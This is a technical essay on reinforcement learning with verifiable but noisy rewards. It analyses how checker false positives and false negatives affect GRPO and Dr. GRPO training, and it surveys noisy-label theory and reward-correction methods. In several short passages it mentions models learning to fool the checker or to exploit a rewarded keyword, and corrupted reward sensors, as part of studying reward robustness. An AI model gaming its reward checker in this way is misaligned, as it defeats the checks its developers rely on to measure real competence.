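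*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* is the most direct challenge, but it varied the number of responses per question and kept the number of passes through the data at one. In Rad and colleagues' equation, extra responses reduce the scatter of the updates without making the average update larger, so it should take extra steps to make up for a low J. More responses did help in practice, with each doubling adding 3.4 points to final accuracy in the fit to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results. With 30% of rewards flipped, 64 responses per question gave a better result than four responses with clean rewards, although clean runs with more responses did better still.

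In that study's preliminary runs, the training reward levelled off well before the end of the single pass at every noise level. This counts against equal end points, because longer training would not have closed the gap if accuracy had levelled off too. But each setting had only one run, and every run used a KL penalty, under which even Rad and colleagues' theory no longer predicts equal end points.

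### The balance with a KL penalty

Rad and colleagues also add a KL penalty to their equation. Its pull grows as the model moves away from the reference, and training stops where it equals the pull of the reward:

β × [L(p) − L(p_ref)] = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p(1 − p),

where L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a wrong response and p_ref is the reference model's probability of one.

Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time, η is ten times β, and 40% of the rewards are flipped. Then p_ref = 0.8, L(p_ref) = ln 4 = 1.386, and J = 0.2. The two sides balance at p = 0.606, where L(p) = 0.430 and the left side divided by β is −0.956. The standard deviation is almost exactly 0.5, so the right side divided by β is −10 × (0.2/0.5) × 0.606 × 0.394, also about −0.956. Accuracy therefore settles at 39%, however long training continues. The same calculation gives the other rows.

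| Rewards flipped | J | Accuracy at the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 87% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 39% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 60% | −0.2 | 13% |

Noise now changes the end point of training as well as its speed, and the sharp boundary at J = 0 becomes a gradual slope. On their project page, Rad and colleagues say the penalty can rescue learning even when J is negative. In this example, it prevents a collapse to zero, but the model still ends below its starting 20%. A large enough penalty could keep the model near 20%, but it would then have learned almost nothing.

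The exact figures deserve caution, because the equation treats its two terms differently. The reward term describes an ordinary gradient step, while the penalty term describes a natural-gradient step. As a result the balance depends on the learning rate, even though an ordinary update multiplies both terms by the same learning rate, which should then cancel. Using ordinary gradients for both gives

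L(p) = L(p_ref) − J/(βσ(p)).

By this formula, holding accuracy at 39% with 40% flips requires a β of about 0.42, ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. With β = 0.01, the value in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, the log-odds would rise by about 41, bringing accuracy to practically 100%. A real penalty also acts on changes in wording and style unrelated to correctness, so its effect could be larger. Still, a coefficient this small probably does not explain the accuracy gap in that study.

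## Why false positives and false negatives do different damage

Two checkers with the same J can train a model at different speeds. Rad and colleagues tested two such checkers in their Python experiment, both with J = 0.3. One refused 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 16.0%. The other accepted 70% of wrong programs and refused no correct ones, and accuracy reached only 14.6%. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. Gupta and Joshi repeat this as a general finding, citing only this experiment.

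The difference is about eight of the 594 problems, averaged over five runs per setting, and it comes from a model that fails most of the time. The equation that explains why false negatives did less harm here also predicts that they will do more harm once the model solves over half of its problems.

### A decay law from the other end of training

Rad and colleagues cite their theory of late training in support of the result. Under this theory, a nearly perfect model's remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the checker makes any false negatives, and in proportion to 1/t² if it makes none. But the run without false negatives, which had 70% false positives, did worse, even though the theory predicts that its error would shrink faster late in training.

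The law holds because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies the update from a rare failure when nearly every reward is 1. A checker that rejects 70% of correct programs keeps the standard deviation near 0.46 no matter how good the model becomes, so this magnification never happens.

A model with 13% accuracy is near the opposite end, where successes are rare. There, false positives keep the rewards varying and prevent the magnification.

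### The calculation at a 13% pass rate

In Rad and colleagues' equation, the speed of learning depends on J/σ, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. The figures below come from applying the equation to their pair of checkers; Rad and colleagues do not report them.

For a question with a pass rate of 13%, a checker with false negatives alone rewards 30% of the correct responses, which is 3.9% of all responses. Then σ = √(0.039 × 0.961) = 0.194, and the gap is 0.3/0.194 = 1.55. With false positives alone, the checker rewards all the correct responses and 70% of the wrong ones, which is 73.9% of all responses. Then σ = √(0.739 × 0.261) = 0.439, and the gap is only 0.3/0.439 = 0.68.

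With false negatives alone, every rewarded program is correct, whereas with false positives alone, 82% of rewarded programs are wrong. In the second case, every rejected program is wrong, but a rejection provides little information because 87% of all programs are wrong anyway. Checkers that make only false positives are common in practice, because a short list of public tests rejects only wrong programs but lets some of them through. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes trusting such a checker's rejections and treating the responses it accepts as unlabelled.

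The ranking depends on the pass rate. False negatives alone leave a rewarded share of 0.3 times the pass rate, while false positives alone leave a refused share of 0.3 times the failure rate. Whichever share is smaller gives the smaller σ and the larger gap. For any J between 0 and 1, and with a for the pass rate,

σ²(false negatives alone) − σ²(false positives alone) = J(1 − J)(2a − 1).

The right-hand side changes sign at a = 0.5, so false negatives do less damage below a 50% pass rate and false positives do less damage above it. At 50%, both gaps are 0.84. At 87%, the two values have swapped, with a gap of 0.68 for false negatives and 1.55 for false positives.

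This resolves the conflict with the decay law. Starting from 13%, the run with false negatives should lead until both runs reach 87%. The run with false positives should lead only after that, as the law predicts. If the equation's learning rate is set to match the clean run, reaching 87% would take about fifteen times as many steps as the experiment ran.

### What changes in groups of eight

J/σ assumes that GRPO uses the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, in which the mean is either zero or at least 12.5%, so it cannot be 3.9%.

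The gap for real groups is still easy to find. A correct response earns a reward more often than a wrong one does, and the difference in probability is J. The gap is therefore J times the difference between the average advantages of rewarded and unrewarded responses. In a group with k rewards, a rewarded response gets √((8 − k)/k) and an unrewarded one gets −√(k/(8 − k)), while in a unanimous group everyone gets zero. Averaging over the binomial distribution of k gives these results at a 13% pass rate:

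- With false negatives alone, the average advantage is +2.41 for a rewarded response and −0.10 for an unrewarded one, so the gap is 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75.
- With false positives alone, the averages are +0.52 and −1.49, so the gap is 0.3 × 2.01 = 0.60.

In a group of eight, the ranking stays the same but most of the difference disappears, because no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65. With exact statistics, a reward under false negatives alone would produce an advantage of almost 5. Repeating the calculation for other group sizes shows how much this limit matters.

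| Responses per question | Gap, false negatives alone | Gap, false positives alone | Unanimous groups, false negatives alone | Unanimous groups, false positives alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 85% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 73% | 9% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 53% | 1% |
| 64 | 1.43 | 0.68 | 8% | 0% |
| Unlimited | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0% | 0% |

Larger groups help mainly against false negatives, because they are more likely to include the rare rewards and they give a more accurate estimate of a low average reward. With false positives alone, most groups of eight already contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses, so extra responses change the average update little, though they still reduce its variance. The crossing point stays at 50% for every group size.

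Discarding groups whose responses all receive the same reward and sampling replacements, as DAPO does, would widen the difference. With groups of eight, the average update per retained group would be about four times as large with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. However, the model would have to write about 3.7 times as many responses to fill each batch.

The equation can also predict the final scores of the two runs, again with the learning rate matched to the clean run. With unlimited groups, it gives 16.4% for false negatives and 14.3% for false positives, close to the measured 16.0% and 14.6%. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, it gives 14.9% and 14.4%, which accounts for only about a third of the measured gap between the runs.

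One likely reason is that pass rates vary across real questions. In Xin's data, about 65% of groups of eight had identical rewards, whereas a uniform pass rate with the same average would give about 9%, so many questions are almost always or almost never solved. On a question the model never solves, a checker with only false negatives produces no update, while one with 70% false positives produces mixed rewards in 94% of groups. The resulting updates do not change the average gap, but they could disturb what the model has learned elsewhere. Nobody has measured how much they contributed to the damage.

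### Without the division by the standard deviation

The asymmetry in the average update comes entirely from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that random errors multiply the expected GRPO update by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. At a 13% pass rate and J = 0.3, a checker with only false negatives leaves 52% of the clean update, while one with only false positives leaves 23%. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its factor is J alone and both checkers leave 30%.

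Under Dr. GRPO, the remaining difference is in variance. The variance of the advantages is about 0.037 with false negatives alone and 0.193 with false positives alone, or five times as much. Most features of a program are unrelated to whether it is correct, and false positives cause larger random changes in those features for the same average progress. Along the one direction that separates correct from wrong responses, false negatives give a single response's contribution about three times as much variance as false positives do, because progress then depends on a few large rewards. Which effect matters more in a real network is unknown.

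Adam divides each step by a running estimate of gradient size, and scatter increases that estimate. Dr. GRPO with Adam may therefore recover some of the asymmetry that removing GRPO's division by the reward standard deviation was supposed to eliminate.

### Experiments that come close to a test

Nobody has run a direct test, which would mean training a model with mirrored error rates, once on problems it usually fails and once on problems it usually solves. Several experiments vary some of the relevant conditions, and they do not support a general rule that false positives do more damage than false negatives.

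Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false negative and false positive rates on Qwen3 8B, but their method of injecting errors cannot separate the effects of the two. For each group, one random decision determined whether to fail every correct program, and another whether to pass every wrong one. If only one of these happens, all the rewards become equal and the update vanishes. If both happen, all the rewards in the group are reversed. Plesner and colleagues prove that exchanging the two rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so any difference between a setting and its exchanged version must be due to chance. With one run for nearly every setting, these differences reached 2.6 points. The best score was 0.860 with 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, and 0.886 with the rates exchanged. Rad and colleagues' difference of 1.4 points would be hard to detect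 in single runs like these.

Egashira and colleagues injected the two errors separately and independently for each response, at rates of 20% and 50%. Training on arithmetic problems with groups of four took the models from about 20% accuracy to 90%. Only one run ended clearly lower, and it had 50% false negatives. The calculation above predicts little difference in this setting, because small groups reduce the asymmetry and accuracy rises from below 50% to above it during training. At a 90% pass rate with J = 0.5, the gaps in groups of four are 0.81 for false negatives and 0.86 for false positives. This difference is in the right direction but too small to explain the run's lower final accuracy.

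*Noise-corrected GRPO* provides the closest evidence on normalization, in two settings that both use Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with J = 0.7. Under Dr. GRPO, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 69.4%. Under GRPO, 20% false positives and 10% false negatives reduced it from 78.4% to 75.7%. Both the algorithm and the direction of the errors changed, so the comparison cannot show which one made the drop in accuracy smaller. Hou compared the two algorithms directly, but only with clean rewards, where Dr. GRPO finished 0.3 and 1.8 points ahead in two runs.

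*Noise-corrected GRPO* also trained models with two existing reward models, and its results suggest that a low false positive rate is not enough to make a good checker. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones, so J was 0.59. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B accepted 22% and rejected 32%, for a J of 0.46. AceMath gave the worse result in all three comparisons, despite its lower false positive rate and higher J. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, reached 52.5% accuracy on GSM8K when trained with AceMath and 64.0% with the other reward model. However, the error rates were measured on correct answers and deliberately altered copies, so they may not apply to the responses that the models wrote during training.

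Group size has had less attention. The GSM8K comparison of 4 and 64 responses per question, made with 30% flips and with clean rewards, does not show whether group size affects false positives and false negatives differently. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between group size and correlated errors as unexplored. Xin's measurements suggest this interaction could matter, because a larger group averages out independent errors but not an error that all its members share. With a correlation of 0.53 between errors in a group, eight verdicts are equivalent to only 1.70 independent ones, and by the same formula 64 would be equivalent to 1.86.

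Difficulty also matters because real false negatives are not spread evenly across easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without access to reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These errors remove rewards where correct responses are rarest. No experiment has injected false positives and false negatives separately on easy and hard questions.

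### Withheld lessons and wrong lessons

Another argument for worrying more about false positives is that they reinforce wrong answers, while false negatives only fail to reinforce correct ones.

The idea predates most work on noisy RLVR. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn to follow instructions in games. A vision-language model, which compares images or video with text, rewarded the agents for completing intermediate steps. Simulated rewards containing only false positives lowered the final score more than those containing only false negatives. The researchers also proved that false negatives leave an upper bound on part of the agent's loss unchanged, while false positives can raise it. They explained that a false positive makes the agent seem closer to the goal than it is. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, agents collected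 rewards for easy movements in the right direction instead of completing harder, well-timed actions.

That result does not transfer directly to RLVR, where a response usually gets one reward at the end and GRPO compares it with others for the same question. The effect of a false negative therefore depends on the other rewards in the group. If a checker rejects the only correct response out of eight and rewards none of the others, the group produces no update. If it rewards another response, the rejected one gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

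At a 13% pass rate with 70% false negatives, about 76% of the correct responses marked wrong are in groups where no response earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from them. At an 87% pass rate, only 12% are in such groups, and the update penalizes the other 88%. False positives follow the opposite pattern. At a 13% pass rate, 88% of wrongly rewarded responses get a positive advantage, while at 87% most have no effect because every response in their group earns a reward. The common description of the two errors therefore fits hard questions but not easy ones.

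False negatives alone can harm training. *TinyV* (2025) trained two Qwen models with a rule-based checker and groups of eight answers, and used a language model to find correct answers that the checker had rejected. It examined how these rejections affected the share of questions that gave a usable learning signal. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false negatives raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

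False negatives can also teach the model a habit when they follow a pattern. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checker which often rejects correct answers in one language pushes the model away from the formatting it uses in that language. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case by rejecting every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But the model still had to solve the problem to earn a reward, so its accuracy recovered after a delay.

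Random false positives do not teach any particular mistake on average, because they reward all wrong answers to a question at the same rate. False positives are more dangerous when they favour a feature the model can reproduce, such as a keyword.

Not every persistent false positive offers such a shortcut. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks with two versions of the reward. One version accepted wrong programs because the original tests missed their faults. They report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.2 points. The false positives recurred on the same tasks throughout training, but the model did not learn to produce more of them.

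## What the theory of learning with noisy labels says about noisy rewards

Since the 1980s, long before RLVR, computer scientists have studied programs that learn to classify from examples with some wrong labels. The quantity J = 1 − FPR − FNR appears throughout their results. They also found ways to correct for the errors, which researchers later applied to rewards. Those methods assume that errors depend only on the true label, which is not the case for many faulty checkers.

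### Random errors in labels

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that has to pick the true rule from a finite list of candidates. Its running example is a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching travellers. Each search gives the wrong verdict with probability η < 1/2, independently of the traveller. The official therefore can't discard a rule after one disagreement, as error-free searches would allow, because even the true rule disagrees with some verdicts. Instead, the official picks the rule that disagrees least often.

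Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with the verdict when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has error d = 0 and disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η. A rule with error ε disagrees with them more often, by ε(1 − 2η). Telling apart two rates that differ by s takes a number of examples proportional to 1/s², so the required sample grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². At η = 40%, this factor is 25.

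For symmetric flips, 1 − 2η equals J. The learning equation of Rad and colleagues describes the average update and leaves out scatter, so it predicts a slowdown of only 1/J, which is a factor of 5 at a 40% flip rate. Five times as many steps would restore the average progress. For that progress to stand out from the scatter as clearly as before, each step would also need roughly five times as many responses, so the total number of responses would again be about 25 times as large.

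### An unbiased loss

Labeling errors are often more common in one class than in the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let each of two classes have its own error rate, a model called class-conditional noise. Suppose 30% of spam emails are labeled "legitimate" and 10% of legitimate emails are labeled "spam". An email that is spam with probability q is labeled "spam" with probability 0.1 + 0.6q, which exceeds one half only if q is above 2/3. A filter trained on these labels would therefore let through an email that is 60% likely to be spam.

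To remove this bias, Natarajan and colleagues replaced the loss, the penalty that training minimizes, with one whose average over the label errors equals the clean loss. Suppose the filter gives an email an 80% chance of being spam. Its logarithmic loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 if the email is spam and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 if it is legitimate. Let a be the new loss when the label is "spam" and b the new loss when it is "legitimate". They have to satisfy

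0.7a + 0.3b = 0.223 (the email is spam),

0.1a + 0.9b = 1.609 (the email is legitimate).

The solution is a = −0.470 and b = 1.840. In general, with ρ_y for the probability that a true label y flips and ȳ for the other label,

corrected loss(y) = [(1 − ρ_ȳ) × loss(y) − ρ_y × loss(ȳ)] / (1 − ρ_y − ρ_ȳ).

The denominator is again J, here 0.6. Dividing by J magnifies the scatter, and the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved grows as 1/J. Such a bound usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed for a given error again grows as 1/J².

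They also proved that reweighting the two labels is enough to recover the right threshold. In the spam example, a mistake on an email labelled "spam" should count 1.5 times as much as one on an email labelled "legitimate".

The amount of data matters a lot in practice. With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy on an artificial problem with two cleanly separated classes. On 270 heart-disease records, it gave 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped and only 57% with 40% flipped.

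### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They put the error rates in a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i carries label j. Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. With two classes, this gives the corrected loss above.

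Forward correction keeps the loss function unchanged and applies the label error rates to the network's prediction. In the spam example, the filter's 80% becomes a 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% chance that the *label* is "spam". The loss computed from that figure is 0.545 for the label "spam" and 0.868 for "legitimate". These losses do not average to the clean loss, but a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data reaches the same optimum as with clean labels.

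Forward correction also avoids negative losses like the −0.470 above. Under backward correction, the loss on an email labelled "spam" falls without limit as the filter becomes certain that the email is spam, so a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by memorizing labels. A later paper, *SIGUA* (2018), links these negative values to overfitting.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by injecting errors into the labels. In the image tests below, 60% of the labels in the affected classes were wrong. In the film reviews, 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other were wrong.

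| Accuracy, % | No injected errors | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

In the image tests, forward correction removed almost all the damage when the researchers supplied the true T, but most of that benefit disappeared when they had to estimate it. On a million clothing photographs with real labeling errors, forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though the researchers computed T from 50,000 photographs with both clean and noisy labels. Training on those 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%. One plausible reason for the small gain is that real mistakes depend on the photograph as well as its class,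 which T cannot represent.

### From labels to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applies the same algebra to rewards. Its confusion matrix C contains the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. Multiplying the list of possible rewards by the inverse of C gives a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, an observed 1 becomes (1 − FPR)/J and an observed 0 becomes −FPR/J.

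With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, these values are 1.5 and −0.167. A correct response earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0. The determinant of C is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is J.

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it uses surrogate rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², which corresponds to Angluin and Laird's 1/(1 − 2η)² for noisy labels. The bound goes to infinity as J approaches zero.

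In their experiments, the correction helped most when the noise was heavy. Across five Atari games, correcting with estimated error rates raised the average score by 85% at a noise setting of 0.1, by 81% at 0.3 and by 649% at 0.7. In CartPole, an agent earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200. At a noise setting of 0.7, a DQN agent scored 17 without correction and 189 with estimated error rates. The offset in the rewards probably explains much of this. If 70% of the rewards turn into −1, each step is worth −0.4 on average, so the agent does best by letting the pole fall immediately.

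RLVR does not have this problem, because a response usually gets a single reward at the end and subtracting the group mean removes any offset. With more than two reward levels, errors can change which responses rank highest. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to corruptions that change the best policy.

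### Errors that depend on the example

All these corrections assume that the error rate depends only on the true label or reward. When it also depends on the particular example (instance-dependent noise), a low average error rate no longer guarantees success.

Angluin and Laird gave a small counterexample with two kinds of example, a and b, both truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and has wrong labels 60% of the time, while kind b makes up 90% and has wrong labels 48% of the time. The true rule, which calls both positive, disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of labels. A rule that calls only a negative disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. More data therefore makes a learner that minimizes disagreements more likely to choose the wrong rule, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

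In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result for rewards. They allowed the corruption to depend on the agent's situation, called its state. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A learner's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. If the corruption can take any form, no learner can reduce its worst-case regret below half the largest possible value.

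The proof pairs each possible world with a twin. If a state's true reward is r in the first world, it is 1 − r in the twin, and the twin's corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other. The robot that avoids the shower to bake cakes may be in the world where the cake reward is corrupt.

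This does not contradict the convergence proof of Wang and colleagues, who point out that their noise follows fixed probabilities. Those probabilities rule out two worlds with the same observed rewards but different true rewards. The ambiguity does arise with answer keys, because a checker that always accepts 15 and rejects 12 gives the same rewards whether the key is right or wrong.

Everitt and colleagues investigated two kinds of extra assumption or information. The first limits corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and only a few others are corrupt. Even then, agents that reason about the likely corruption can come close to the maximum regret. The second is feedback about a state from outside that state, such as a judgement of the shower that a supervisor makes elsewhere.

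Language models get something like this second kind of help. The theorem allows every combination of rewards, so one state's reward gives no information about another's, but a language model uses the same parameters for every question. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found that a model trained with wrong answer keys for half its questions initially improved on those questions too.

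### What changes in RLVR

In RLVR, the model writes its own training examples, whereas a classifier's come from a fixed source. The surrogate reward remains unbiased as the model improves, because the calculation treats correct and wrong responses separately. However, the share of rewarded responses that are correct rises with the model's pass rate, even if neither error rate changes. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, that share is 27% when the pass rate is 5% and 97% when it is 80%.

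The noise rates can also change during training, for example when a model learns to use a keyword that the checker rewards. The theory treats arithmetic slips, unfinished answers and attempts that happen to fool the checker as one class, but training changes their proportions. A bad update also affects future data, because a model that stops writing correct answers has none left to reinforce, whereas a classifier that gets worse still sees the same examples.

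In classification, a wrong label pulls the prediction towards the wrong class on every pass, but in RLVR, a wrong answer key reinforces an error only if the model writes the keyed answer. Yang and colleagues call a wrong key active if the model writes its answer and inactive if the model cannot match it.

Even with a fixed answer key, the checker's false positive rate depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose the correct answer is 12, the key has 15, and the model answers 12 half the time and 15 a tenth of the time. The checker rejects every correct response and accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, so FNR = 1, FPR = 0.2 and J = −0.2. If the model never wrote 15, J would be 0. If training raised 15 to four fifths of the wrong answers, J would be −0.8.

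Class-conditional correction does not help with this question. Suppose one question in ten has such a key, the rest are graded without error, and the model answers each question correctly half the time. Over the whole set, FNR is 10%, FPR is 2% and J is 0.88. Dividing every reward by 0.88 restores the average signal but also makes the push towards 15 about 14% stronger. Getting the sign right would require a separate J for each question, and estimating those amounts to finding out which keys are wrong.

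### Estimating the error rates

Every correction needs the error rates, and each theory has its own way of finding them.

| Source | How to estimate the rates | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin and Laird | Take the lowest disagreement rate among all candidate rules | The true rule among the candidates, one error rate below 50%, and a search that can be infeasible |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Try several pairs of rates and keep the pair with the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels | Held-out labels with the same kind of errors |
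| Patrini and colleagues | Train a network on the noisy labels, then read T from its predictions on the clearest example of each class | An unmistakable example of each class, and a network that predicts noisy labels accurately |
| Wang and colleagues | Take a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same action, then count departures from it | Many repeats, independent errors, and a true reward that never varies |

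These requirements are hard to meet in RLVR. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts does not help with a rule-based checker, which makes the same mistake each time it grades the same response. Polling several language models requires their errors to be independent, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Choosing noise rates by the reward on held-out questions would favour a model that had learned to fool the checker. Estimating the rates from clear-cut examples can also mislead, since a checker may make few errors on easy problems and many on hard ones.

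Yang and colleagues add that a full matrix of label errors does not suit RLVR because the possible wrong answers form an open set. Reducing each response to "correct" or "wrong" leaves only two error rates to estimate, but hides the differences between questions. The most direct way to estimate these rates is to run the checker on responses whose correctness is already known, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* does before correcting the policy gradient. The number of such responses needed to estimate J to a given relative accuracy again grows as 1/J².

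## Correcting the policy gradient for known error rates

Researchers who know a checker's error rates can adjust the rewards so that the average update matches the one from a perfect checker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied the backward and forward corrections from classification to RLVR. *Noise-corrected GRPO* adapts the backward correction to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Both methods improved accuracy in experiments. But when every question has the same error rates, the algebra implies that a correction should change little, so it is unclear where much of the gain comes from.

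### Deriving the two corrections

For a single question, the policy gradient is the average over the model's responses of reward × g. Here g is the gradient of the response's log-probability, the direction in which the parameters must move to make that response more likely. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward, which for rewards of 0 and 1 equals

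corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

If errors depend only on whether a response is correct, the observed reward equals FPR + J × true reward on average, so the corrected reward equals the true reward on average. The checker's errors do not affect g, so the average of corrected reward × g is the clean policy gradient.

The forward correction changes the weight on each g and needs only the FNR. Weights that achieve this are FNR for an accepted response and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. A correct response then has an average weight of

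(1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0,

and a wrong response has an average weight of

FPR × FNR + (1 − FPR) × (FNR − 1) = FPR + FNR − 1 = −J.

Both results fit the formula J × true reward − J. The constant −J drops out of the average update because the probabilities of the model's responses sum to 1, which makes g average to zero over them. The forward correction therefore gives J times the clean gradient. The FPR affects only the size of the step, so the method doesn't need it.

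In the earlier example with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, the backward values were 1.5 and −0.17, and the forward weights are 0.3 and −0.7. Apart from scale, each is the observed reward minus a constant. The backward correction subtracts the average observed reward of a wrong response (FPR), and the forward correction subtracts that of a correct response (1 − FNR).

Any other constant, including zero, would give the same average direction, so uncorrected rewards also produce J times the clean gradient. The constant affects only how much the gradient estimates vary, and they usually vary least when it is close to the average reward. If neither method subtracts a group mean, the backward constant therefore suits questions the model mostly fails and the forward constant those it mostly solves.

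### What remains after subtracting the group mean

GRPO and Dr. GRPO subtract the group mean, which removes any constant. The forward weights then become identical to uncorrected rewards, and the backward correction becomes multiplication by 1/J. In Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty, the corrected objective is

(1/J) × reward term − β × KL = (1/J) × (reward term − Jβ × KL).

A corrected run is thus the same as an uncorrected run with a KL coefficient of Jβ and a learning rate multiplied by 1/J. Adam cancels most of the change in learning rate, so the main remaining difference is a weaker KL penalty, which anyone could set without knowing the error rates.

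*Noise-corrected GRPO* motivates its correction by proving that, under a fixed KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. As in the earlier KL calculation, the effect is tiny at β = 0.01, the value used in the paper's experiments. Under an idealized Dr. GRPO, a model that starts at 20% accuracy with J = 0.1 would still reach 99.98%, so the theorem cannot explain losses of tens of points.

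A weaker KL penalty cannot replace the correction when J is negative. Dividing by J then reverses the update so that it favours correct answers, although swapping the two rewards would do the same. The forward correction cannot reverse the update because it uses only the FNR, which does not determine the sign of J.

The forward weights do have an effect if the implementation doesn't subtract the group mean. When every response in a group is rejected, each one then gets a weight of FNR − 1, whereas GRPO would make no update. A high FNR also makes rejections count for less. At an FNR of 70%, an acceptance has weight 0.7 and a rejection −0.3, which is sensible when the checker rejects most correct answers. These differences average out over many samples, but not within a single batch.

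### Why GRPO cancels the backward correction

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also removes the factor 1/J. Suppose the checker accepts two of five responses, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, so J = 0.7. Uncorrected rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.548 (dividing by G − 1, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* does), which gives advantages of +1.10 and −0.73. Corrected rewards are 1.286 and −0.143, with a mean of 0.429 and a standard deviation of 0.782, which gives the same advantages.

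The remedy is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. Errors add variance to the corrected rewards, so the method subtracts their expected contribution:

Z = variance of corrected rewards − [r̄ × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − r̄) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²,

where r̄ is the mean corrected reward and estimates the pass rate. In a large group, Z is simply r̄(1 − r̄), the variance of clean rewards at that pass rate. In the example, Z = 0.612 − 0.245 = 0.367. Dividing by √Z gives advantages of +1.41 and −0.94, about 29% larger than before.

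This can work even in small groups. With an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 10% and a pass rate of 50%, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses over all possible groups of five is 1.54 with clean rewards, 1.08 with uncorrected noisy rewards and 1.56 with √Z.

Dividing by √Z also lengthens the step more for hard questions, which restores the weight that clean GRPO would give them. With the same error rates and large groups, uncorrected GRPO keeps 70% of the clean update on a question with a 50% pass rate, but only 36% on one with a 5% pass rate.

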